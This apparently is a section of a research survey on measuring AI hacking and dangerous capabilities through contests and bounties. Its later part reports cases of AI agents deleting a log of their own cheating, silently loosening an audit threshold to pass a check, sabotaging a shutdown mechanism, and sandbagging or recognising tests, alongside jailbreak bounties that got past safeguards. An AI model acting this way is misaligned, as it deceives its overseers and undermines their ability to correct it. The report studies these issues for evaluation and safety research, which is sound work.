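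AI agents have shown greater hacking ability since Codegate. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built for testing attacks.

The DEF CON contest in August 2026 is even harder to interpret, because the published ranking lists teams, with no separate entry for AI agents. 김 (2026) reports in *세계 해킹 올림픽서 순수 한국팀 첫 세계 2위...'데프콘 34'서 시선* that 686 teams attempted the qualifier, up from 195 a year earlier, 12 reached the final, and BlueWater, a multinational team, won. At least one finalist had help from an AI company, but the ranking doesn't separate out the points that any team earned through AI.

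AI may have helped more teams to enter, though the increase could have other causes. A DEF CON team is also unlike the individual attacker an evaluator might have in mind. CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) describes a joint Brazilian team with about 73 participants.

The previous year's final is better documented. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that teams solved two of the 2025 challenges with a lot of help from language models, and that the models were of little use on the rest. In April 2026 the company judged that AI still could not by itself solve most challenges at the hardest contests.

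### Teams that bring their own agents

In Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark, a contest for company security teams, many teams included both humans and AI agents. Agents had their own accounts on the platform, so the organiser could see which teams used them. Seventeen of the top 25 teams (68%) used agents, compared with 16 of the next 75 (21%).

Teams that used agents may have performed better because the agents helped them, or because stronger teams adopted agents sooner. Woollacott (2026), in *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box*, quotes the company's researchers as saying that their findings do not establish that AI caused the better performance. The agents' accounts earned 4.6% of all points. This is a minimum for AI's share, because people can also get answers from a model and submit them from their own accounts.

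The number of teams that solved every challenge also rose, from two in 2024 to three in 2025 and fifteen in 2026. The median solve came 26 hours into the contest in 2024 and 13.8 hours into it in 2026. The organiser had changed the challenges and different teams had entered, so AI is only one of several possible causes. Whatever the cause, the contest is now saturated, because fifteen teams reached the maximum score.

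### The argument that open contests are finished

In May 2026 a player from TheHackersCrew, a leading international team, argued in *The CTF scene is dead* that the scoreboards of open online contests no longer measure human skill. The player recalls that early versions of GPT-4 could solve many medium-difficulty challenges from a single prompt. With Claude Opus 4.5, agents could solve nearly all such challenges and some hard ones. A team could leave agents running for the first hour, then have its members work on the remaining challenges. Teams that refused to use AI fell behind, so rankings increasingly reflected willingness to use it.

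According to the essay, contests are not even a good measure of skill with AI, because most of the software a team needs is free or easy to produce. This is the essay's most important point for elicitation, because teams running similar software on the same few models add little to one another's attempts.

The author answers several replies that were already circulating. Some players argue that the hardest finals still contain challenges that AI cannot solve. Include Security makes the related point that in many contests a challenge loses value as more teams solve it, so those that every agent can solve end up worth little, and the rest decide the winner. The author accepts that AI cannot solve everything, but replies that very few people reach such finals, and that they must first get through easier qualifiers that agents can increasingly solve.

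Each side is right about a different part of the scoreboard. The hard challenges still identify an exceptional team, and they matter to an evaluator looking for the upper limit of capability. But they don't help rank the teams in the middle, where an evaluator would look to find out whether an agent is as good as an ordinary professional.

Other players compare language models to chess engines, which have not killed chess. The essay answers that chess players may not consult an engine during a match. Some people tell organisers to adapt, but the essay argues that tricks to confuse the models soon stop working, and that challenges written to defeat agents often turn into guesswork for people. Haris Pylarinos, the chief executive of Hack The Box, is more optimistic. He told Pogorelec that AI appears mostly alongside the strongest practitioners and makes human judgment more important. His company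 sells contests and training, and its data support the first claim but not the second.

The essay rests mainly on one player's experience and gives no counts to show that the best teams are leaving. But evidence from organisers supports its central claim. *We Had to Ban 65 CTF Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* describes how the organisers of Brigham Young University's contest checked the 2026 results from the top down. They banned 65 of the first 75 teams (about 87%) for cheating before they had a clean top ten. They had disqualified very few teams the year before, though they admit that they may not have looked as hard.

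### Losing the human baseline

These changes affect evaluators because a contest rank depends on who else competes. Suppose an agent solves 20 challenges and ten of 100 human teams solve more, so the agent comes 11th. The next year, 30 of the other 90 teams run the same agent and each solve one more challenge by hand. The agent now comes 41st, although it still solves 20. Someone who compared the two ranks would wrongly think AI had fallen behind people, because the agent's rank fell when more teams started using it.

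Time horizons have the same weakness because they depend on how long people take. If AI help lets people finish every challenge in a quarter of the time, a model's 80-minute horizon falls to 20 minutes, even though the model solves the same challenges. An evaluator who uses human times from a 2026 contest could therefore report a decline in a model that has not changed.

Organisers have tried to keep a human baseline in two ways. *ritsec 2026*, an organiser's account of one student contest, describes a strict ban on using language models to solve challenges. An earlier contest, Kalmar, gave a separate scoreboard to teams that declared they made little use of language models. There was no prize for leading it, so teams had little reason to lie. This makes the Kalmar list more believable for an evaluator, although teams that choose to go without AI may not be typical. Contest platforms have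 also added settings that let organisers permit or restrict AI, as CyLab Academy notes, but these can't stop someone from opening a chatbot in another window.

Hugglestone and colleagues recommend supervised assessment, which would work for small groups in a room. But it would not reproduce a field of 8,000 teams, and large fields were one of the attractions of open contests.

An evaluator could instead use contests from before AI was any good at them. People competed in those without AI help, but the solutions have been online for years, so a model may have been trained on them. New challenges avoid this problem, but people can now use AI to solve them. Few contests after 2025 can offer both unseen challenges and people working without AI. Neurogrid, which had a separate field of human-only teams, came closest.

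### What a bigger budget buys

*The CTF scene is dead* also calls open contests "pay-to-win", because a team that can afford to run more agents for longer will solve more challenges. This is plausible, but there are no per-team spending figures like those from DARPA's final, and some results suggest limits to what money can do.

The formula for the benefit of extra teams also applies to extra attempts by one agent. If each attempt has a 5% chance of solving a challenge and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give a 64% chance and 60 give 95%. If the chance is one in 10,000, 60 attempts give only 0.6%. With many attempts, an agent will therefore solve nearly every challenge that its model can sometimes solve, and almost none of the others. This would explain why Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour of the Airbnb contest and only two in the next two days, and why CAI stopped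 scoring at Dragos with more than half the contest left.

Money therefore matters most in contests where many challenges are just within a model's reach. Open contests of medium difficulty fit that description, so the essay's complaint is more convincing for them than for the DEF CON final. Money also buys access to a better model, and no scaffold in Tang and colleagues' study could make up for a weaker one.

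An AI agent that cost less than $100 nearly won a university contest. Alias Robotics reports that its own model, supplemented occasionally by other models, cuts the cost of processing a billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) from $5,940 to $119. If so, the same money would pay for 50 times as many attempts, though using less capable models would offset some of that advantage.

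Evaluators need not treat the effect of spending on contest results as an error, because attackers have budgets too. But the results seldom include how much each team spent. A tenth-place finish that cost $100 and one that cost $100,000 are very different evidence about who could carry out an attack.

One remedy is for the organiser to supply the models. *과기정통부, 2026 AI 해킹방어대회 시상식 개최* (안, 2026) describes a South Korean government contest that did so in 2026. It attracted 260 teams, and the 40 finalists worked with four AI models developed in South Korea. One hidden task required them to design agents that would analyse and solve security problems. Supplying the models makes it easier to see what the entrants contribute, but the result shows only the most that people can get out of those four models. As with results under the ARC Prize's limits on computing, this may fall well short of what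 the best commercial models could do.

### Fewer people to write the challenges

Evaluators who enter existing contests depend on other people, often volunteers, to write the challenges. *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, by the security company OtterSec, explains why some challenge writers may stop. They often write a challenge to teach a particular idea, and they learn whether it worked from the people who struggle with it. They don't get that feedback if contestants hand the challenge to a model.

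According to *The CTF scene is dead*, some of the best contests have already ended, including PlaidCTF. In April 2025, PlaidCTF was one of only two contests, out of the seven Anthropic entered, that were too hard for Claude. Contests that hard would now be among the most useful to evaluators because easier ones are saturated, but they also take the most work to write.

The decline is not universal. DEF CON's qualifier more than tripled in size, and other organisers are changing their formats. For example, the International Capture the Flag competition added challenges about AI agents in March 2026 (ACTION Institute, *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026*, 2026). Such challenges may keep students interested, but the results can't be compared with earlier years, so an evaluator cannot use them to follow a trend.

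An evaluator can also have new challenges written. Tang and colleagues did this with support from a security firm and got 17 that no model could have seen. But no set stays new for long, and an evaluator who commissioned a fresh one for every important model would have to pay for work that contest organisers had been providing for free.

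## Bug bounties and the disclosure of dangerous findings

Contest organisers need a steady supply of new challenges, and hard ones are getting scarcer. A bug bounty avoids this problem because people search for flaws in real products. The organiser pays for each valid report, does not need to rank participants, and can leave the offer open for years. The results can stay private because only the product's owner has to read a report to act on it.

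Bounties usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, which gives people a reason to search where others have not. Contestants in a competition all work on the same tasks. In AI vs. Humans, four agents solved the same 19 challenges, but under the usual bounty rule only the first agent to solve each challenge would have been paid.

Some programmes called bounties are instead time-limited contests. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, found five programmes that paid for reports of bias in AI systems. All five were time-limited contests, and the published prize pools ranged from $7,000 to $24,000. Several AI safety bounties have also had closing dates and a few fixed prizes.

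### AI agents on a bug-bounty leaderboard

HackerOne, which runs bounties for other organisations, admitted AI agents in February 2025, and by the summer an agent from the start-up XBOW led its US leaderboard (Prins, *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*). The agent then reached first place worldwide for the second quarter, according to *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025). Waisman, who works at XBOW, took this as proof that AI can perform "at the highest level of security research".

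HackerOne's leaderboard is a poor measure of that. It ranks entrants by reputation, a running total of points for the reports they submit. *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcomes of 1,044 of the roughly 1,060 reports XBOW submitted, and HackerOne's rules show how many points each outcome earned.

| Outcome | XBOW's reports | Points per report |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | +7 |
| Accepted but not yet resolved | 303 | +7 |
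| Duplicate of another report | 208 | −5 to +2 |
| Informative, but needing no action | 209 | 0 |
| Not applicable | 36 | −5, or 0 if the sender withdrew it |
| New or awaiting review | 158 | None yet |

XBOW claims in the same post that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real security problem, but by its own figures, owners had accepted only 433 (49%) of the 886 reports with a decision. Even if every duplicate described a real flaw, the share of valid reports would be 72%. XBOW's security staff had reviewed the reports before sending them, so the agent's unaided accuracy may have been lower.

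XBOW's 433 accepted reports were worth about 3,000 points before any bonuses. Under the rules in HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation*, a bounty adds 10 to 50 points, and payments well above the programme's average add the most. A person who found ten flaws that each earned the full 50-point bonus would have 570 points in total, less than a fifth of XBOW's total. A high rank therefore depends mostly on how many acceptable reports an entrant can produce, and XBOW's agent could scan thousands of websites at once.

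For an evaluator, the individual findings are better evidence than the rank. Over 90 days, programme owners rated 54 of XBOW's 885 reports critical and 242 high. One report concerned a previously unknown flaw in a Palo Alto Networks product, which affected more than 2,000 machines. But XBOW's post doesn't include the cost of the search or the number of sites the agent searched without success, so readers can't work out a success rate.

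In August 2025 HackerOne began listing AI-powered groups separately from individuals. HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins said in the company's *Hacking in the Age of AI* that AI agents did consistently well on flaws with predictable behaviour, while individual researchers still found most of the serious ones. HackerOne sells crowdsourced testing, so it has a commercial interest in human researchers being seen as valuable. Still, his account fits the contest results, in which agents solved the easier challenges quickly and then stalled.

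HackerOne's 2025 figures include more than 560 valid reports from fully autonomous agents. According to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), AI-driven reports began to surge in February 2026, and there were 130% more reports in the third quarter than a year earlier. Public programmes were affected more than private ones. Open-source projects also received more duplicates, because several people had run AI tools on the same code.

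HackerOne now requires proof of identity from anyone who wants to report to a bounty programme. Its AI agents handle close to half of all reports, mostly by closing obvious duplicates, spam and trivial reports. Bounties open to anyone have thus become expensive to run, because of the work of sorting reports rather than the rewards paid for them.

### Palisade's Misalignment Bounty

From 5 August to 9 September 2025, Palisade Research offered money for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Palisade received 295 submissions and awarded prizes to nine of them: one of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250. The prizes totalled $3,750, half of what Palisade says it offered in its two hacking contests that March.

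Each contributor sent a prompt, a description and a self-contained software environment so that Palisade could rerun the case. Palisade ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 in each environment and used a language model to search the records for genuine misbehaviour. People then examined all the examples and chose the winners. Some of the eight criteria concerned the quality of the evidence, such as whether the behaviour arose without a contrived prompt. Others, such as "viral potential", concerned publicity.

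In the entry that won the top prize, the agent had to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle by working out the moves itself. It instead wrote a program to generate them, and when the game recorded the cheating in a file, the agent deleted the file. In another winning entry, an agent had to audit transactions and satisfy a checking script that required more anomalies. The agent lowered the threshold for a high-value payment from 10,000 to 1,000 and did not mention the change when questioned afterwards. Only two of the five transactions it reported would have counted under the original rules.

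These cases prove that such behaviour can happen, but they don't show how often it does. Contributors could rewrite a scenario until it met the criteria, and Palisade did not vary the prompts to see which details mattered. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and they published the submissions so that others could run those tests. They also cite an earlier experiment in which o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. The bounty's 3% award rate doesn't measure frequency in this way, because it depends on what people submitted and what the judges found striking.

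The bounty also tested agents' inclinations more than their abilities. Deleting a file takes almost no skill, and the case was worth $1,000 because the agent did it unasked. An evaluator learns little from this about the upper limit of a capability.

### Buying tests and scaffolds

In late 2024 the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) offered to pay outsiders for methods rather than results. It asked for new tests of what AI agents can do on their own, such as copying themselves across the internet, and for scaffolds that would bring out more of a model's ability. Applicants first submitted a design or proposal, and those who went on to build a test received £2,000 for computing. The institute expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful test. It extended the first deadline by two weeks because so many people were interested.

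These are close to professional rates, whereas the CAI team earned about $1.50 an hour in Palisade's contests. The arrangement also avoids the problem of outsiders lacking access to the strongest models, because once the institute has a scaffold, its staff can run it on any model a developer lets them test, including unreleased ones.

Unlike a contest organiser, the staff must choose which proposals to support before anyone knows which will work. The institute's announcement covers only the terms, so it does not show whether outsiders' scaffolds outperformed those its staff had built.

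### Bounties on biological safeguards

AI developers use bounties to test the safeguards that stop their models from helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The usual target is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to a list of forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one in an invitation-only programme in 2024.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests of a safeguard that uses separate AI systems to screen a model's inputs and outputs. In the first, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to break a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, Anthropic then opened an improved version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four got past all eight questions. Anthropic judged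 one of the four methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four participants $55,000 in total.

Too much changed between the tests for this to be strong evidence for open entry. The prototype had refused many harmless requests, and the improved version refused far fewer, which may have made it easier to get past. The public test had eight questions instead of ten, and an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would not have this help. Participants in the first test spent more time on average, about 16 hours compared with 11.

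The public test is better evidence about how long a bounty should run. All four successes came on the sixth and seventh days, so if Anthropic had closed the test after five days, it would have reported that nobody had passed all eight questions. However, Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third day, so the money may partly explain the late successes.

OpenAI has kept its biological bounties private. It opened the first in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can act on a computer (OpenAI, 2025), and repeated it for GPT-5 two months later (OpenAI, 2025). The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026) had a shorter list of questions. OpenAI says its public bounty for safety issues does not cover jailbreaks.

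| Programme | Who could take part | Task for the top prize | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, prototype | Outside jailbreakers, by invitation | Ten questions, one method | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, public test, February 2025 | Anyone | Eight questions, one method | $20,000 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, May 2025 | Invited researchers | One method that works across many topics | $25,000 |
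| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Vetted researchers | Ten questions, one prompt | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, September 2025 | Vetted researchers | Ten questions, one prompt | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Vetted researchers | Five questions, one prompt | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 onwards, July 2026 | Vetted researchers | A universal jailbreak | $50,000 |

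The terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 9 July make the bounty a continuing programme. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement. On 27 July the programme stopped covering GPT-5.5, leaving only GPT-5.6. OpenAI said it would tell its researchers about later changes.

Anthropic's May 2025 programme gave participants early access to safeguards it had not yet released. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (Anthropic, 2025) records that, when the programme ended, participants moved to a new invitation-only one for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic says it limited entry so that it could answer submissions promptly, and does not give secrecy as a reason.

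### Reaching an ability and measuring it

A successful jailbreak shows that someone can reach an ability despite the safeguards, but not how great the ability is. In Anthropic's public test, the grader compared each answer with one from a model that had no safeguards, so a participant could at best recover what the unprotected model would have said. An evaluator who wants to measure a model's biological knowledge would do better to test the unprotected model directly and save the effort of getting past the safeguards.

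Confusing the two had serious consequences in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government placed export controls on it and on a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

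Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. By this account, the bypass worked but gave attackers no new capability. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

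Anthropic was defending its own product, but comparing it with other models is the right way to measure how much the bypass added. According to CyberScoop, officials had reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. That argument is sound about access, but it would justify alarm only if the same method unlocked abilities that other models lacked. Anthropic says the report did not show this, though a determined attacker might have taken the method further than the Amazon researchers did.

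Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale that scores these questions separately. "Capability gain" measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and a finding that scores zero on it scores zero overall. The other scores cover how many tasks the method works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily someone could learn of it. Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have helped attackers a great deal, but it would add nothing today because every scanner detects the flaw.

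### What organisers publish and what they keep back

Contest organisers normally publish the ranking and often the challenges, and entrants post their solutions. DARPA also required its finalists to release their whole systems. Organisers of safeguard tests usually publish less. For its public test, Anthropic released the number of participants, the hours they spent, how many passed each question and the winners' names. For a month-long contest in 2025 to make AI agents misbehave, Gray Swan (2025) reported totals of 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes against 22 models, which it had kept anonymous during the contest.

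Publishing totals like these carries little risk and helps readers judge how hard people tried, but the totals can mislead. About 3.4% of the attempts in Gray Swan's contest succeeded, but the 62,000 successes could have come from 62,000 different methods or from a few dozen that many people reused. An evaluator would draw very different conclusions from each.

Kucenko and colleagues describe three common arrangements for handling findings, taken from a report by the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group. Delayed full disclosure lets a researcher publish after an agreed time without asking permission. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher and the product's owner agree on what to publish and when, and publication usually follows a fix. A non-disclosure agreement prohibits publication. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements for its earlier bounties cover all prompts, model answers,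 findings and communications.

Vetting lets a developer share unreleased systems with outsiders and keeps casual users away from the forbidden questions. It also makes the pool of participants smaller and probably less varied, which weakens the main reason to involve outsiders. A non-disclosure agreement prevents a working method from spreading before the developer has blocked it. But it may put off researchers whose careers depend on publishing, and it stops participants from warning other developers whose models might have the same weakness.

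Secrecy also removes much of a bounty's value as public evidence. A $50,000 prize that went unclaimed for a year would be a good sign for the safeguard if hundreds of capable people had tried for it, but would mean very little if only six had. If a nondisclosure agreement covers all findings, outsiders may not learn whether anyone has won.

### Openness and restriction

The usual argument for openness comes from software security. In its draft scale, Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers, and the US government's position that disclosure serves the national interest in "the vast majority of cases". HackerOne has promoted openness to testing. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in January the company published a standard for protecting people who test AI systems in good faith, so that fear of legal trouble would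 not deter them.

The comparison with software holds only if someone can fix the flaw. A software company can fix its program before the finder publishes. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous would have no fix, and a jailbreak that one developer has blocked may still work on another developer's model. The case for restricting publication is therefore much stronger for biology than for hacking, and stronger for a working method than for a score.

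Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks includes a score for how easily an attacker could obtain the jailbreak. One that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity rating, which is reasonable as a description of the risk. But a developer can also keep the rating down by persuading the finder to stay quiet, even though the safeguard is just as weak.

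There is fairly good evidence that openness helps. A member of the public caught the error that had produced the wrong winner in the 2016 poker competition, and XBOW's own breakdown of its reports shows that the company exaggerated their accuracy. Twitter, by contrast, did not publish the scores of the winning entries in its 2021 bounty for bias in its image-cropping software. The Algorithmic Justice League called this a missed opportunity, because nobody else could see how the scoring had worked in practice.

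Evidence of harm is harder to find. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an attack from a public report of a flaw, or by studying the repair. This is a risk of disclosure in general, but it is not an example of a contest causing damage. There are few records of what outsiders have done with the systems that DARPA's finalists released, and attackers have no reason to say where they learned a method. The lack of known harm is therefore only weak evidence that publication is safe.

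A developer can also let selected outsiders check a finding without publishing it. CyberScoop reports that during the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic gave the security expert Katie Moussouris a copy of the research on bypassing its safeguards. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong. Outside checks like these are much better than taking a company's word for it, and they don't spread a working method. However, Anthropic chose to show Moussouris the research and reported the government researchers' verdict itself, so the public still depends on the company for much of what it knows.

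## Sandbagging by models and by entrants

A contest can also understate what AI can do if the model, or the people who enter it, hold back. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) notes that in sport, sandbagging means playing below one's ability to gain an advantage later. Researchers have run experiments on sandbagging models, but claims about entrants are mostly inferences from their incentives.

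### Why prompting cannot rule it out

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers to a representative set of questions. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would bring out such answers. The prompt can't supply the ability itself, for example by including a French dictionary in a test of translating French words. A tester would therefore have to rule out every untried prompt to prove that a model lacks an ability.

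Sandbagging makes this old problem worse. When a model fails because of a clumsy set-up, better tools and prompts usually bring some improvement, so the team knows to keep going. A model that fails on purpose may not improve with any of them. *Propensities Please* (2026) adds that a sandbagging model performs below its true ability, which the tester may not know.

When a model fails to capture a flag, the contest organiser sees only the failure, not the reason for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that a monitor with access only to a model's actions would struggle to tell deliberate underperformance from a lack of ability. The model's written reasoning can help, but outsiders can't always see it. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, could read that model's reasoning but not that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An ordinary contest entrant is unlikely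 to get more access than Apollo had.

### Models trained to hide an ability

Nobody has a list of commercial models known to sandbag, so researchers make their own sandbagging models. In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to do as badly as a much weaker model. They used the password to confirm that the ability was still there, then tried to recover it without the password.

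Fine-tuning on a single correct example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code, but MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, took a few hundred examples. Examples from one set of problems also restored performance on others. When the researchers had only poor examples but could mark the model's answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts, still recovered most of the ability as long as the examples weren't too bad. The weakness of fine-tuning is that it needs good examples, which become harder to supply as models become more capable than the people testing them.

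*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team had 160 person-hours to work out which, without training the models. The second team classified only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three honest models and declared only one model, a sandbagger, fit to deploy. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

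Training was more useful than the final score suggests. One correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in both sandbagging models. The investigators caught one model this way but ran out of time to try it on the other. That model held back only on InterCode-CTF, a hacking test on which earlier teams had accidentally failed to elicit full performance. The investigators had suspected it after prompting raised its score by 8 percentage points, but they changed their minds in the second round. Later analysis suggests that a demonstration of the hacking task would have exposed it. Demonstrations of tasks on which the models weren't holding back did not help.

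Training also raised the scores of some honest models, so an improvement does not prove that a model was sandbagging. This may not matter to an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do, since the higher score is the better estimate either way. Taylor and colleagues are cautious about generalizing from their results. They had one team of investigators and ten models, counting a practice round, and they had directly trained some of the models to sandbag. This is a fair imitation of what a dishonest developer might do, but a model that began to sandbag without being trained to might be easier or harder to detect, and its ability might be harder to restore.

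Reinforcement learning has proved less dependable than it looked in 2024. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform on biology and AI research tasks. On one coding test, the original model passed about 65% of test cases and the altered one about 20%. Reinforcement learning failed to restore the most thoroughly altered version, but fine-tuning on good examples did so within about 100 training steps. On biology questions, ten steps of fine-tuning raised accuracy from 80% to 98%. Fine-tuning supplies the correct behaviour directly, so it doesn't rely on the model's own attempts.

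Jang and colleagues also found that current commercial models would sometimes reason about holding back in training if they knew enough about how the training worked. The models mostly lacked the inclination to act on this reasoning.

### Whether more entrants would help

Having many entrants helps little if they all use the same sandbagging model. If the model held back on every hacking task, however the task was presented, every entrant would get a low score.

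Variety among entrants might help if the model held back only under certain conditions. One of the sandbagging models in the British exercise performed at full capability when the scaffold described its tools in a slightly different format. A large field with many scaffolds might have found that format by chance. The other model needed a password that nobody would type by accident, so a field of any size would probably have missed it.

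Most entrants cannot use the more reliable remedy, retraining, because they reach commercial models over the internet and seldom have the means to retrain them. They can retrain a model they have downloaded, as the 2025 ARC Prize winners did, but the strongest models are not available for download. Developers can retrain their own models, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that they do so. Developers can also look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, although *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that such methods vary from model to model and carry over poorly between kinds of deception.

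Entrants in an open competition choose different models, so if one developer's model held back, an entrant using another developer's model might still solve the challenge. This protects an estimate of what AI in general can do, but not an estimate for the model that held back.

The published contest results show no sign of sandbagging by a model. In AI vs. Humans, the one challenge that no agent solved was also the hardest for people, as would be expected if the agents simply lacked the ability. But the contest was not designed to detect sandbagging, so this is only weak evidence against it.

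### Models that recognise tests

To hold back only on tests, a model would have to recognise them. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. Apollo Research later found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at the extra-high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. These were tests of deception and sabotage in invented scenarios, so the rate on a hacking challenge could be quite different.

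OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Mowshowitz expects future versions to be aware of every test unless OpenAI changes course. GPT-6.2 Astra also did slightly worse on some biology tests, which made Mowshowitz worry about sandbagging, though mostly out of a general concern about it. A small drop like this could have many causes other than sandbagging.

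A model can also recognise a test without deliberately failing it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could underperform undetected when OpenAI pushed it to, which shows ability but not inclination. The publication Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if the model sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he is very worried that the model already does this on safety-related tasks. Williams is well placed to judge, but this is his opinion rather than a finding. The AI Security Institute found no instances of GPT-6 Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted, although the model may have recognised that as a test too.

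*Propensities Please* describes a more direct way to look for a link. The researchers give a model harmless questions that it has already answered correctly, but tell it that the questions stand in for a dangerous-capability evaluation. Because they have its earlier answers, they do not have to guess its true ability. However, they also give the model a goal and a reason to score low, so the experiment tests whether it would sandbag in those circumstances, not whether it does so on real evaluations.

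Nobody seems to have published a comparison of test awareness in live contests and ordinary tests. The closest evidence is an OpenAI experiment that reran more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks in simulation. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. But the original sessions used several models, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed awareness in only 2.8% of the same simulated tasks, so much of the gap may come from the model rather than the simulation. OpenAI also found that models reasoned about grading or monitoring at almost identical rates in simulated and real work.

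A model in a live hacking contest will probably recognize that it is being tested, because a request to find a secret flag looks much the same as it does in a laboratory. Bug-bounty work on real websites gives fewer clues. A model could still mistake that work for a simulation, since the AI Security Institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated.

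### Why entrants might hold back

A company whose scaffold is its product has a reason to keep its best version out of a contest, especially if the rules require entrants to publish their code. DARPA required this, but it also offered millions of dollars. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who built CAI, complain that large developers leave important details out of their reports. They write that Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives neither the design of the agent nor the cost of its hacking results, some of which took up to 30 attempts. This is a competitor's complaint about secrecy over methods, and it does not show that anyone has entered a deliberately weak system.

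Fear of a poor public rank probably keeps companies away more often than it makes them underperform. It may explain why nine start-ups declined Palisade's invitation. Chatbot Arena provides better evidence that developers care about their rank, since some published only their preferred variant's score. That selectiveness, however, raised published scores.

Contests on real software give entrants another reason to hold back because, unlike a flag, an unreported flaw in a popular program stays useful to an attacker after the contest ends, until someone else finds it and the maker fixes it. A rising prize can also reward waiting. Someone who found a winning prompt for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biological bounty in May 2026 could have gained an extra $25,000 by waiting until the top prize doubled in July, though another researcher might have reported one first. There is no public evidence that anyone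 waited, and non-disclosure terms would make it hard to find out.

Developers may also want their models to look less dangerous than they are, to avoid extra safeguards or a delayed release. Greenblatt and colleagues compare a laboratory that hides a model's abilities from auditors to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions. The British exercise shows that a developer could train a model to score low and probably get it past investigators who could not retrain it, but it is not evidence that any company has done so. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, and released the model with stronger protections. Developers also have a reason to want high scores, because skill at hacking helps to sell a model to security companies.

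Outside entrants usually have no stake in making a developer's model look safe, which is an advantage of open contests. Their independence would not help much if the developer had trained the model to hold back, since the model would hold back for them too.

### CAI's pauses

CAI is the best-documented case of an entrant stopping early. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that it ranked sixth overall during the first three hours of AI vs. Humans, "before we paused operation". CAI also stopped early, or did something similar, in three later contests.

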